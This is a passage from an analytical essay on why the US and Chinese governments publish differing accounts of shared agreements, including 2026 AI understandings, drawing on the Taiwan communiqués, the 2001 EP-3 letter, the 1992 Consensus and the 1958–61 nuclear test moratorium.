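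The gap between the two texts affects the result through p, the yearly chance of a dispute over what the arrangement means. Suppose that in half of all years a quarrel over something else, such as chip exports or arms sales to Taiwan, tests the arrangement. Quarrels are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, with those that bear directly on AI near 0 and remote ones near 1, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. Each text also has a position on the scale, and under that text every quarrel below that position is a reason to suspend the arrangement. If Beijing's text is at 0.6 and Washington's is below 0.5, a quarrel at 0.5 is a reason to suspend under Beijing's text only, and the governments dispute the meaning. They agree about quarrels that fall below both texts or above both. With another 5 percentage points for disputes that would have happened anyway, p is 5 percent plus half the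 gap.

| Washington's text | Beijing's text | Gap | Yearly chance of a dispute | Average yearly value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 15% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 35% | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 55% | −12 |

The two governments together do best with the closest pair, but each is tempted to move away from it. If one shifts its text by 0.1 toward what its public likes best, p rises by 5 points and each side loses 2. Suppose the government that shifts also gains 3 at home. It is then better off by 1 whatever the other does, while the other loses 2. If both shift, each gains 3 and loses 4, leaving both worse off by 1. So the accounts can drift apart even though neither government wants a wide gap.

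A difference between two official texts matters to the extent that it could affect a dispute between the governments. A difference only in names can't, so the governments can choose whatever names they like. "SI" and "AI" come close to that case as long as Washington treats them as synonyms. A difference over whether the AI dialogue is part of "strategic stability" matters more, because it could affect a dispute over Taiwan.

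The model also assumes that each public judges only its own government's text. In 1988 Putnam made a similar assumption, that people at home pay little attention to politics on the other side, and considered it fairly realistic. But in May 2026 journalists and policy institutes were comparing the American and Chinese accounts within days. If a public turned against a deal after seeing the rival's version, having two versions would lose its advantage.

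### Why not sign one text?

Governments can publish two accounts only because they have not signed a text that would settle the matter. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) gives four reasons why states so often go without one (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007). A government may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, be able to change the deal later, or reach an agreement quickly.

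Lipson considers an agreement informal to the degree that it lacks the state's fullest backing. He looks at the rank of the people who make it and at its form, which can range from a detailed written document to an unspoken understanding. Presidents made most of the AI understandings between Washington and Beijing, but the form of these understandings is informal, since the public has only what each government published about them.

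An informal agreement lets a government leave a deal's most embarrassing implications vague or unstated, at home and abroad. If governments choose informality for this reason, their accounts should differ most on the points that would have been most contested in a ratification debate. The trade accounts of May 2026 fit this fairly well. Washington left out the tariff cuts and Beijing left out the $17 billion, and each government probably omitted the part it would have found hardest to defend at home. The September 2026 text on AI incidents fits Lipson's fourth reason better, if the person close to the Chinese negotiating team was right that there was no time to settle the specifics.

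The drawback of an informal deal is that a state can abandon it more easily. Lipson points out that a ratification debate brings together the officials, legislators and private groups with an interest in an agreement, who then help to sustain it while the government carries it out. A deal announced only in two separate press releases doesn't build this support.

The parties may also discover that they had different bargains in mind. Lipson mentions the Bretton Woods monetary system, under which the United States publicly promised to convert dollars into gold at $35 an ounce. The promise lasted only because European central banks had agreed not to convert their main dollar holdings. Washington had made its own unspoken promise to restrain inflation, but nobody had written down how much inflation was too much. Germany and France came to believe that Washington had broken that promise and abandoned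 the agreement not to convert, and the system fell apart.

### What is a softened promise worth?

If a government signs nothing and also plays the deal down at home, its rival may wonder whether the promise is worth anything. The reasoning behind that worry comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which is about threats. Fearon models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, which continues in view of both publics until one attacks or gives way. The leader who gives way suffers politically at home, and this loss, called the audience cost, grows the longer the contest lasts. Because a bluffer would be reluctant to risk that loss, a rival can learn from a public threat whether the leader means it. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose leaders face stronger audiences, should be able to signal their intentions more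 credibly than autocracies.

Applied to promises, this reasoning counts heavily against differing accounts. A government has something to lose if it breaks a promise it made plainly to its own public. If it mentioned only a "guiding target", it has almost nothing to lose, and its rival knows this. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, make a similar point about threats. Vague wording lets a leader escape blame, but if the other side foresees the loophole, the threat loses some of its bargaining force. So on Fearon's reasoning, serious commitments should appear in both accounts in plain, matching words, and a softened account is a warning that the government that issued it may not deliver.

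Washington and Beijing published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in matching words, but China nearly completed its soybean purchases without ever confirming at home that it had pledged to make them.

China may have less of this kind of credibility to lose. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (2010) argues that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public can't reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy failed. A government that controls the media gains flexibility at home but loses some of its ability to convince foreigners that it can't back down. If so, Beijing could print Washington's text word for word in every newspaper and still do little to prove its commitment, although officials and generals might hold the leadership to it. Washington would therefore lose more credibility than Beijing by softening the text.

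### The case for private assurances

Defenders of differing accounts can question whether audience costs amount to much. Snyder and Borghard looked for them in the crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders nearly always avoided threats that would lock them in. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's deeds matched his words, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. On this evidence, a government that softens its public account gives up little. But it also has less reason to soften it, because a public that judges a policy by its substance will not forgive an unpopular concession for being described more gently, unless the description hides the concession.

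*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) offers a better reason for muted public statements. In its model of a crisis, both the state making a threat and the state receiving it have a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be just as effective because the leader who receives it can give in without doing so publicly. Extended to readouts, this means that a government might accept a weaker public promise from its rival because a stronger one would have made the concession impossible. It also suggests that whichever side conceded more will soften its readout.

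Beijing's vagueness about farm purchases fits that prediction, since China was the buyer. Lima does not fit it, since China made the concession there and published it anyway, perhaps because nobody in Beijing minded.

Kurizaki explains why a private understanding might be useful but leaves it with limited credibility. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that private reassurance can be credible because it is private. A leader who secretly reassures an enemy while facing serious opposition at home takes a risk, because the enemy can reveal what he said and his domestic opponents will punish him for it. He can't control whether that happens, so the enemy may reasonably infer that he means well. Yarhi-Milo tests this on the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the 1993 Oslo accord, and on Nixon's private assurances to Chinese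 leaders in 1972. The declassified records that Burr (2003) introduced in *Nixon's Trip to China* include some of Nixon's assurances about Taiwan.

This reverses Fearon's reasoning. The further a leader's public account falls short of what he told the rival, the more harm the rival could do by revealing the difference. A softened readout can therefore accompany a more credible promise, provided the leader made a definite promise in private. If he was vague in private too, the rival has nothing to reveal.

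Other work also finds that words without an obvious cost can carry information. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that states that come to see another as hostile respond by arming, realigning their alliances or even striking first. Because so much depends on how a rival reads a state's intentions, even "cheap talk" can change the rival's beliefs. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Anne Sartori's argument that states' need to protect a reputation for honest bargaining makes even their private threats more believable. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which states reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative public story, because the story is costly to maintain for a state that is secretly hostile. This last argument supports two accounts that are both friendly, but not an account that presents the deal at home as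 a victory over the other side.

### When each side is right

Yarhi-Milo's argument is strongest when a promise is definite, recorded and unpopular at home, and when the leader has opponents who could use it against him. An American president who privately promised to relax chip controls would meet all these conditions, since members of Congress would attack him as soon as Beijing revealed the promise. A Chinese leader who made a similar promise would run less risk because he has no opposition party to fear and his government controls the press, though rivals within his own party might still use it against him. So a private American promise probably reassures Beijing more than a private Chinese promise reassures Washington.

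The White House has also weakened this mechanism by routinely announcing Chinese promises. A threat to reveal a secret promise matters only if such revelations are unusual and people believe them. Beijing has learned to answer these announcements by saying that its policy is consistent, or that businesses will follow the market. It would probably respond the same way to a leaked American account of a private Chinese commitment on AI.

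Fearon's reasoning is stronger when a promise is popular or dull. Few people in either country would object to a promise that the two governments will warn each other of a serious AI accident. Revealing it would embarrass nobody, so private reassurance adds no credibility. Both governments have little to fear from stating it plainly, so vagueness about it is more suspicious than vagueness about tariffs.

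The best quantitative evidence on how governments weigh a rival's words comes from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) uses machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the crisis to compare Soviet statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Private statements moved those assessments more than public ones, which were noisier. This fits poorly with Fearon's argument, and it suggests that a rival may still believe what a government says in private when its public statements are milder. But the documents concern willingness to fight, and a rival may read offers of restraint differently.

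Actions moved the White House more than either kind of statement. China's soybean purchases would therefore be persuasive whatever MOFCOM says about them, because American exporters can count the shipments. Restraint in AI is much harder for a rival to see, so when two governments describe it differently, each has less conduct by which to judge the other.

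## How did the United States and China live with two readings on Taiwan?

Washington and Beijing have kept up an understanding about Taiwan since 1972 without agreeing on what it means. It is a good test case for differing accounts because troops, missiles and fighter jets are hard to hide, so each side can count the other's.

The dispute goes back to 1949, when the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing. The defeated Nationalists kept Taiwan, which they governed as the Republic of China. Each government claimed to be the only lawful government of a single China. The United States recognized the Nationalist government until the end of 1978 and has recognized the PRC since then.

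### One document, two positions

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Beijing in October 1971 to draft the communiqué that Nixon would issue in Shanghai at the end of his visit the next year. The successive drafts are in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*. In Kissinger's conventional first draft, the two leaders agreed, resolved and expressed hope together, and stated separate positions on only a few subjects, including Taiwan.

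Two days later the Chinese answered with a draft that set out Beijing's views on revolution, Vietnam, Korea and Japan at length, each followed by "The U.S. side stated" and a row of dots for the Americans to fill in. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Premier Zhou Enlai thought the American draft gave a false impression of agreement. Kissinger came to like the Chinese format, because open disagreement would reassure each side's allies that it hadn't betrayed them and would make the few points of real agreement more believable.

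The Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972 has two paragraphs on Taiwan, one from each side. In the Chinese paragraph, China states that Taiwan is one of its provinces, that Taiwan's "liberation" is an internal affair, and that American forces must leave. The American paragraph took more work to write.

In the first American draft, Nixon acknowledged that all Chinese on either side of the strait maintain there is one China. The United States "takes note of that position" and supports a peaceful resolution of Taiwan's "ultimate relationship" to the mainland, which implied that the relationship was still unsettled. The Chinese draft kept the "acknowledges" clause almost word for word and replaced everything after it. Under the new text, Washington would encourage the Chinese to settle "this internal question," support nothing that might separate Taiwan from China, and withdraw its troops from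 the island once it had left Indochina. By the last meeting of the October visit, Kissinger had agreed that the United States would not challenge the Chinese position, but he warned his hosts that he had gone beyond official policy and could not promise that Nixon would accept the whole formula.

In the final text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in its own history of the communiqué, Washington "acknowledges" a position that it attributes to all Chinese, on the mainland and on Taiwan alike, namely that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. The United States "does not challenge that position" and reaffirms its interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves. It also says it will reduce its forces on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes."

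In the American sentence, Washington reports that Beijing and Taipei both hold that there is one China, which was true of both governments in 1972. It promises not to dispute that view but takes no position on whether it is right. Beijing did something similar in 2026 when it said that it "respects" the name "super intelligence" without adopting it. The American sentence was still slightly inaccurate as a report. John Holdridge, one of Kissinger's aides, recalled the State Department objecting that some people on Taiwan thought of themselves as Taiwanese and did not accept that the island was part of China.

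Kissinger later wrote that he had adapted the Taiwan formula from a State Department planning paper of the 1950s, and that nothing else he said or did impressed Zhou as much. The phrase "constructive ambiguity" is usually credited to him. By his account, he valued the formula because it let both sides keep their principles and get on with opposing the Soviet Union.

#### An agreed explanation

Kissinger and Qiao Guanhua, a Chinese vice foreign minister, settled the wording between 10:30 p.m. on February 25, 1972, and 1:40 the next morning. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), the draft called for a settlement "by the Chinese themselves," and Nixon wanted to add "on both sides of the Strait." Qiao agreed, saying that this was the meaning anyway, but refused after consulting Zhou. Beijing had accepted Kissinger's principles in full and saw no reason for more changes.

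But in exchange, Zhou offered to let the Americans explain the communiqué as if the words were there, and Beijing would not object. Kissinger said he would tell the press and other governments that this was a mutual understanding with Beijing's approval, and Qiao raised no difficulty. Beijing probably cared about the printed words because "both sides" would have made Taipei look like an equal party to the settlement.

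In the transcript, one government authorizes the other's interpretation of a shared text but declines to print it. Recent readouts lack this kind of evidence. The transcript also shows how much the two men knowingly left unsettled. Kissinger's colleagues wondered whether the sentence covered the small offshore islands that Taipei held, and he remarked that if Beijing moved against them, "we will not be able to wave a piece of paper at you."

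Nixon had gone further in private. On February 22 he told Zhou that "there is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China," and that there would be no more official statements calling Taiwan's status undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy." The record came out in December 2003, according to *China/Taiwan*, a Congressional Research Service history of the policy updated to January 2015. For three decades, Beijing knew that the private promise was much stronger than the public sentence, while the American public did not. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker found that Nixon knew he had to appear concerned about Taiwan to placate constituencies at home, though he and Kissinger rarely thought about the island.

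### One English verb, two Chinese verbs

President Carter and the Chinese leadership announced on December 15, 1978, that they would open full diplomatic relations on January 1, 1979, in a text usually called the normalization communiqué or the 1979 communiqué. The English version still uses the verb "acknowledges" in its statement on Taiwan, but the verb in the Chinese version changed.

| Communiqué | English | Chinese | What Washington acknowledges |
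|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | "acknowledges" | 认识到, "is aware that" | What all Chinese on either side of the strait maintain |
| 1979 | "acknowledges" | 承认, "recognizes" or "admits" | "The Chinese position"; in Chinese, "China's position" (中国的立场) |
| 1982 | "acknowledged" | 承认 | The same as in 1979 |

Chinese speakers use 承认 both for admitting a fact and for recognizing a government, so it is not simply a mistranslation of "acknowledges." But in English, Washington "recognizes" the PRC as the sole legal government of China and, one paragraph later, "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese text uses 承认 in both places. A reader who has only the Chinese text can reasonably conclude that the United States accepted the claim to Taiwan in the same way that it accepted the government.

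When the Senate debated its Taiwan legislation in February 1979, Senator Jacob Javits of New York pointed out the difference between the English and Chinese texts and said it was very important that Washington not subscribe to the Chinese position either way. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, replied, "We regard the English text as being the binding text." He added that the word "acknowledge" determined what the United States had done.

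That answer satisfied senators, but Chinese officials went on citing 承认. Treaty law does not normally let one party choose between two equally authoritative versions, but neither government ever took the communiqué to court. Washington still explains the word as Christopher did. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) explains it as meaning acknowledging but not endorsing.

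The governments also released separate, openly conflicting statements with the communiqué. Beijing wrote that the Taiwan question "has now been resolved between the two countries." Washington wrote that it expected the question "will be settled" peacefully by the Chinese themselves. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States provides Taiwan with defensive arms and treats any attempt to decide its future by force as a "grave concern."

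Some Americans thought the wording had drifted too far. In July 1982, Senator John Glenn complained that the 1979 text had dropped the phrase about all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait. He argued that Washington had previously noted the dispute as a bystander but could now be read as a party to it that accepted Beijing's side. He also quoted a May 1982 letter in which President Reagan assured the Chinese party chairman, Hu Yaobang, that American policy would rest on the principle "that there is but one China." That sentence did not include the word "acknowledge." Glenn said the State Department had called the policy essentially unchanged at every step.

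### The 1982 communiqué and its private companions

Normalization left U.S. arms sales to Taiwan unresolved. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, objected angrily in December 1978 when he understood that Washington meant to continue them, but he went ahead with normalization. By 1982 Beijing was threatening to downgrade relations unless the sales ended.

In the third U.S.-China joint communiqué, dated August 17, 1982, China describes peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy. With that "in mind," the United States says that it does not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan, that the sales will not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intends to reduce them gradually, leading over time to "a final resolution."

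Reagan's government sent at least four other messages that summer, to people who would have disliked the communiqué on its own. The table lists three of them.

| Date in 1982 | Recipient | Message | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | President Chiang Ching-kuo, Taipei | The Six Assurances | Taipei published a version on August 17; Washington released the cables in 2020 |
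| August 16 | Chiang | The Assurances again, and a promise to keep watching Beijing's intentions | Later, through former officials |
| August 17 | The secretaries of state and defense | Any reduction depends on China's peaceful conduct | A journalist's book in 1999; the full signed text in 2019 |

In the Six Assurances, Washington told Taipei what it had not conceded to Beijing. According to the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto U.S. embassy, which lists them from the declassified cable, the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan, to consult Beijing about those sales, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate. An earlier cable ended with a further, blunter promise: "U.S. arms sales to Taiwan will continue."

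Reagan's officials negotiated with Beijing and reassured Taipei at the same time. In a July 1982 memorandum at the Reagan Library (2025), staff sought approval for both a negotiating cable to Arthur Hummel, the ambassador in Beijing, and a slightly amended "message of reassurance" to Chiang. To keep the reassurance deniable, James Lilley, the American representative in Taipei, delivered it as a memo with no letterhead or signature. Taipei wanted to publish it, and Secretary of State George Shultz agreed on one condition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020): "there should of course be no linkage to President Reagan."

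Even this memo read differently in translation. Fredrick Chien, the vice foreign minister who translated it for Chiang, wrote that the United States "cannot support" Beijing's position on sovereignty, which goes beyond saying that Washington had not changed its own.

Reagan's memorandum to his cabinet secretaries matters most because it changed what the communiqué required. He wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely upon the continued commitment of China to the peaceful solution" of its differences with Taiwan, and that the quantity and quality of the weapons would depend on the threat from the PRC. He was pleased with the bargain and noted in his diary that "the P.R.C. made all the concessions."

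Beijing read the same clauses the opposite way. Its foreign ministry said on the day of the communiqué that peaceful reunification was purely China's internal affair, and rejected any attempt to tie the communiqué to the Taiwan Relations Act. On that reading, Washington had promised to wind down its arms sales in a document where China only described its own policy.

The two readings did not require the same conduct. If China built up its forces opposite Taiwan, American arms sales could rise under Reagan's reading but still had to fall under Beijing's. The two governments therefore disagreed about what the United States had committed to do, and the phrase "in mind" hid that disagreement. Government lawyers gave Washington another way out in September 1982, when they told a Senate subcommittee that the communiqué held "parallel and interrelated statements of policy" and imposed no obligation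 under international law.

### What happened to the arms sales

For a few years Washington behaved as though the communiqué bound it. It announced about $800 million in arms sales for fiscal 1983 and then lowered the figure by roughly $20 million a year. At that pace the sales would have reached zero in about 2023. But the communiqué did not mention technology, and American companies helped Taiwan design its own fighter in the 1980s.

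President George H. W. Bush broke the pattern on September 2, 1992, when he announced the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan. China had begun to buy advanced Russian fighters, and Bush was running for reelection. He made the announcement in Fort Worth, Texas, in a speech to the workers who built the planes, and maintained that the sale was consistent with the communiqués. Beijing protested and pulled out of talks among the major powers on limiting arms exports to the Middle East. In 1994 Congress went further than Bush and declared by law that the arms provisions of the Taiwan Relations Act take primacy over the 1982 communiqué.

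| When | Sale | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1983 | Announced level for the whole year | About $800 million |
| September 1992 | 150 F-16 fighters | About $6 billion |
| August 2019 | 66 F-16V fighters | About $8 billion |
| December 2025 | The largest package to that date | $11 billion |
| 2026 | A second package, on hold | $14 billion |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because one is a year's total and the others are single approvals that Taiwan pays for over many years. The amounts are also not adjusted for inflation, and $800 million in 1983 is about $2.6 billion now. But no adjustment would make these figures show a gradual reduction.

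Both governments still cite the 1982 communiqué. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Reuters reported that he would probably invoke it, perhaps during a stop at the National Archives (*Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xi's officials had also asked Washington to stop delivering weapons that Taiwan had already ordered. Trump had called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip."

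That remark is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Washington would not consult Beijing on arms sales. A month after the May summit, *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026) reported that the diplomat Michael DeSombre had confirmed to Congress that the assurances still stood but had given no date for the sale. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) described an arms package that was still stalled at the end of September, and Taiwan's defense minister said the Americans had assured him that policy had not changed. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) expected Washington to wait because the two presidents had two more meetings planned that year.

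Such a pause suits the ambiguity well, though it doesn't help Taiwan's air force under either interpretation. Beijing can count it as a step toward what Washington promised in 1982, and Washington can say that nothing has changed.

### "Very sorry"

Governments have also used two readings to end a crisis in a single exchange. On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China detained its crew of 24. Beijing demanded a formal apology (道歉). Washington replied that its plane had been flying lawfully in international airspace, so it had nothing to apologize for.

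On April 11 the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter in English that contained the words "very sorry" twice, once for the loss that Wang's family and the Chinese people had suffered and once for the plane's entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. The letter contained no apology for the collision or the surveillance. The Chinese official version rendered "very sorry" as 深表歉意, which means roughly "expresses deep apology." The phrase is stronger than an expression of sorrow but weaker than 道歉 ("apologize").

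The Chinese press reported that the United States had apologized, while American officials told Americans it had not. The crew flew home the next day.

This exchange was easier to manage than Taiwan for two reasons. First, each side's part was clear and almost immediate. Washington sent a letter, and Beijing released 24 people. No later quarrel could undo that, so it didn't matter that the two publics understood the exchange differently. Second, the negotiators left the hard question for a meeting the following week. In the letter, Washington "acknowledged" that China intended to raise American reconnaissance flights there, using the same verb as in 1972 for much the same purpose.

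The letter secured the crew's release but left the two militaries with no shared rule for the next encounter. American surveillance flights resumed in May, and Beijing has objected to them ever since. China returned the EP-3 in pieces that July, asked for about $1 million in compensation, and rejected an American offer of $34,567.

### The 1992 Consensus

Beijing and Taipei have their own formula, and its history is less encouraging. In the early 1990s they needed to settle practical matters such as authenticating each other's documents and tracing registered mail. Neither would deal with the other as a government, so each set up a nominally private body. These bodies met in Hong Kong from October 28 to 30, 1992, but could not agree on how to mention "one China."

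Taipei and Beijing never signed a joint text on "one China". In early November 1992, Taipei's negotiating body proposed that each side state its own interpretation orally. Beijing's body replied on November 16 that both sides supported the one-China principle and sought unification, but that talks on routine matters need not address what "one China" meant. Beijing took it to mean the People's Republic, while Taipei took it to mean the Republic of China. On that basis, the heads of the two bodies met in Singapore in 1993 and signed their first agreements.

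Su Chi, a politician in Taiwan's Nationalist party, the Kuomintang (KMT), coined the name "1992 Consensus" for this years afterwards because it was vaguer than "one China, different interpretations." Critics denied there had been a consensus. Raymond Burghardt, who ran the American office in Taipei, said in 2001 that the two sides had exchanged faxes that amounted to an agreement to hold talks, and added, "I'm not sure why you could call that a consensus."

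In a March 2008 phone call, China's president, Hu Jintao, told President George W. Bush that he was ready to resume talks with Taipei on the basis of the 1992 Consensus. Xinhua's English report included the explanation that both sides recognized one China but agreed to differ on its definition. The Congressional Research Service noted that Xinhua's Chinese report named the consensus without explaining it. Xinhua thus gave foreign readers the looser version and left domestic readers free to assume the stricter one.

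The formula helped the two sides reach agreements while both used it. Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT became Taiwan's president in May 2008 and endorsed it, and over the next eight years the two sides signed 23 agreements on direct flights, tourism, trade and other matters. Ma kept telling people in Taiwan that the formula allowed "different interpretations." Beijing seldom mentioned that part but generally did not contradict him.

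Then the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had never accepted that Taiwan belonged to any "one China," took power in Taipei. In her inaugural address on May 20, 2016, the new president, Tsai Ing-wen, recognized as historical fact that the 1992 meeting had taken place and produced some joint understandings, but she did not repeat the formula. Beijing's Taiwan office called the speech an unfinished exam paper, and in June it announced that the official channel between the two sides had stopped because Taipei had not affirmed the consensus.

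Tsai had not broken any of the 23 agreements, but she had declined to say "1992 Consensus" (九二共识), and Beijing treated the omission as a breach. The usual distinction between commitment and framing does not hold here, because saying the phrase was what Beijing had bargained for. Beijing had been content to let Taipei interpret the phrase in its own way as long as Taipei kept using it.

Beijing later left little room for two meanings. In January 2019 Xi said the consensus meant that both sides belong to one China and will work together toward reunification. In the same speech he promoted "one country, two systems," the arrangement for Hong Kong, as the model for Taiwan. Tsai answered that Taiwan had never accepted the consensus, and Xi's definition made the consensus harder for the KMT to defend. Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, has not endorsed it either, and the official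 channel remains closed.

### Why the communiqués outlasted it

The Taiwan formulas let Washington and Beijing work together against the Soviet Union from 1972 and open embassies in 1979. Under them, American troops left the island and the defense treaty ended, as Beijing wanted. Taiwan went on governing itself, bought weapons, and became a democracy, and there has been no war over the island.

The wording doesn't explain all of that. For most of the period China lacked the ships and aircraft to take the island, and it had to reckon with the American navy. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 even though all three communiqués were in force, and President Clinton responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups. A skeptic can fairly argue that peace depended on military power and that the communiqués only helped keep the conversation polite.

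Still, the wording itself mattered, as the fate of the 1992 Consensus helps to show. Both formulas relied on a "one China" that each side defined for itself. Every American president since Nixon has been willing to repeat Washington's formula, because saying "acknowledges" and "does not challenge" causes very little political trouble at home. A DPP president who endorsed the Consensus would have contradicted the party that elected her. A deliberately vague formula has to be politically easy for later leaders to repeat, and its drafters can only guess who those leaders will be.

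The communiqués also required little day-to-day action. They put off the question of who Taiwan belongs to, and neither government had to act on its own reading to keep the arrangement going. The exception was the clause on arms sales, which is the one they have fought over. In it the United States said it intended to reduce its sales gradually, which gave Beijing something to measure. A promise to warn a rival about an AI accident is more like that clause than the sentence on one China, because a warning is useless if the two sides put off deciding when to send it.

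Repeating the same words was difficult because each side kept trying to change them. Clinton wrote secretly to President Jiang Zemin in 1995 that the United States would "oppose" Taiwan's independence, and the public version later became "don't support." After George W. Bush met Jiang in 2002, the Chinese press reported that he opposed independence (反对), while American officials insisted he had said only that he didn't support it. Opposing independence would mean taking a side on the outcome. Bush reportedly told his officials, "I'm not a nuance guy," and that the two words were the same to him.

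Beijing's willingness to wait may have mattered more than the exact words of the communiqués, which never recorded it. In 1973 Mao Zedong told Kissinger that China could do without Taiwan for a hundred years, but Xi has said that the two sides cannot hand the problem down from generation to generation. David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, said after the September 2026 summit that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. Washington has said so after nearly every summit, and its wording has changed little.

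## How did parallel statements restrain nuclear weapons in the Cold War?

The Taiwan communiqués gave Washington and Beijing a common text that each could read in its own way. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow sometimes had no common text and relied on parallel unilateral statements, as they did on nuclear tests in 1958, uranium and plutonium in 1964, and short-range warheads in 1991. In the 1980s they also kept to the limits of a treaty that the US Senate had never approved.

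### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, the Soviet leader, complained that Moscow had promised in "bold headlines" to stop, then added in "small type" that it might test again if the American series went ahead. The series went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. Khrushchev had been reluctant to stop alone, telling a Japanese visitor in March 1957 that people would take it for weakness, according to Papers Past's *Russian Plans*, a newspaper report from the time.

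The American offer followed a conference in Geneva where scientists from both blocs concluded that a worldwide network of control posts could detect nuclear tests. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a permanent ban and said that the United States would not test for a year after they began, unless the Soviet Union tested first. His advisers had discussed a nine-month pause, but Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that Washington would seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready.

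The talks opened on October 31, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs on November 1 and 3. On November 7, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and for almost 34 months none of the three nuclear powers tested a bomb.

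| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |

During the pause in testing, the two promises came to differ. In August 1959 Moscow said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Four months later Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States considered itself free to test from January 1960 and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Nobody had settled whether France counted as one of the "Western powers," and Moscow later used the French tests to justify its own.

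The two sides had also not agreed on what counted as a test. Eisenhower's statement said the United States would continue "laboratory-type experimentation" on weapons. Over the next year and a half, scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out 35 small experiments in which plutonium or uranium briefly underwent fission, each releasing less energy than half a pound of explosive. The government disclosed them decades later. An American lawyer could have defended them as laboratory work, but a Soviet official who learned of them in 1960 would surely have called them tests.

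Large tests were hard to hide. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from Soviet atmospheric tests, and both countries had seismographs. But a small underground blast could pass for an earthquake, and the control posts that the scientists had recommended did not exist.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly. At the end of August 1961, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall started to go up, it announced that it would test again, and it exploded the first bomb on September 1. At the end of October it set off the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) counts 715 Soviet tests in all, which puts nearly a fifth of them in 1961 and 1962. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet military must have been getting ready while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United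 States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

The 1963 treaty that followed banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year. According to an official arms control history released by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), Moscow withdrew the offer after the treaty and said each country's own seismic instruments were enough.

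### Uranium and plutonium, 1964

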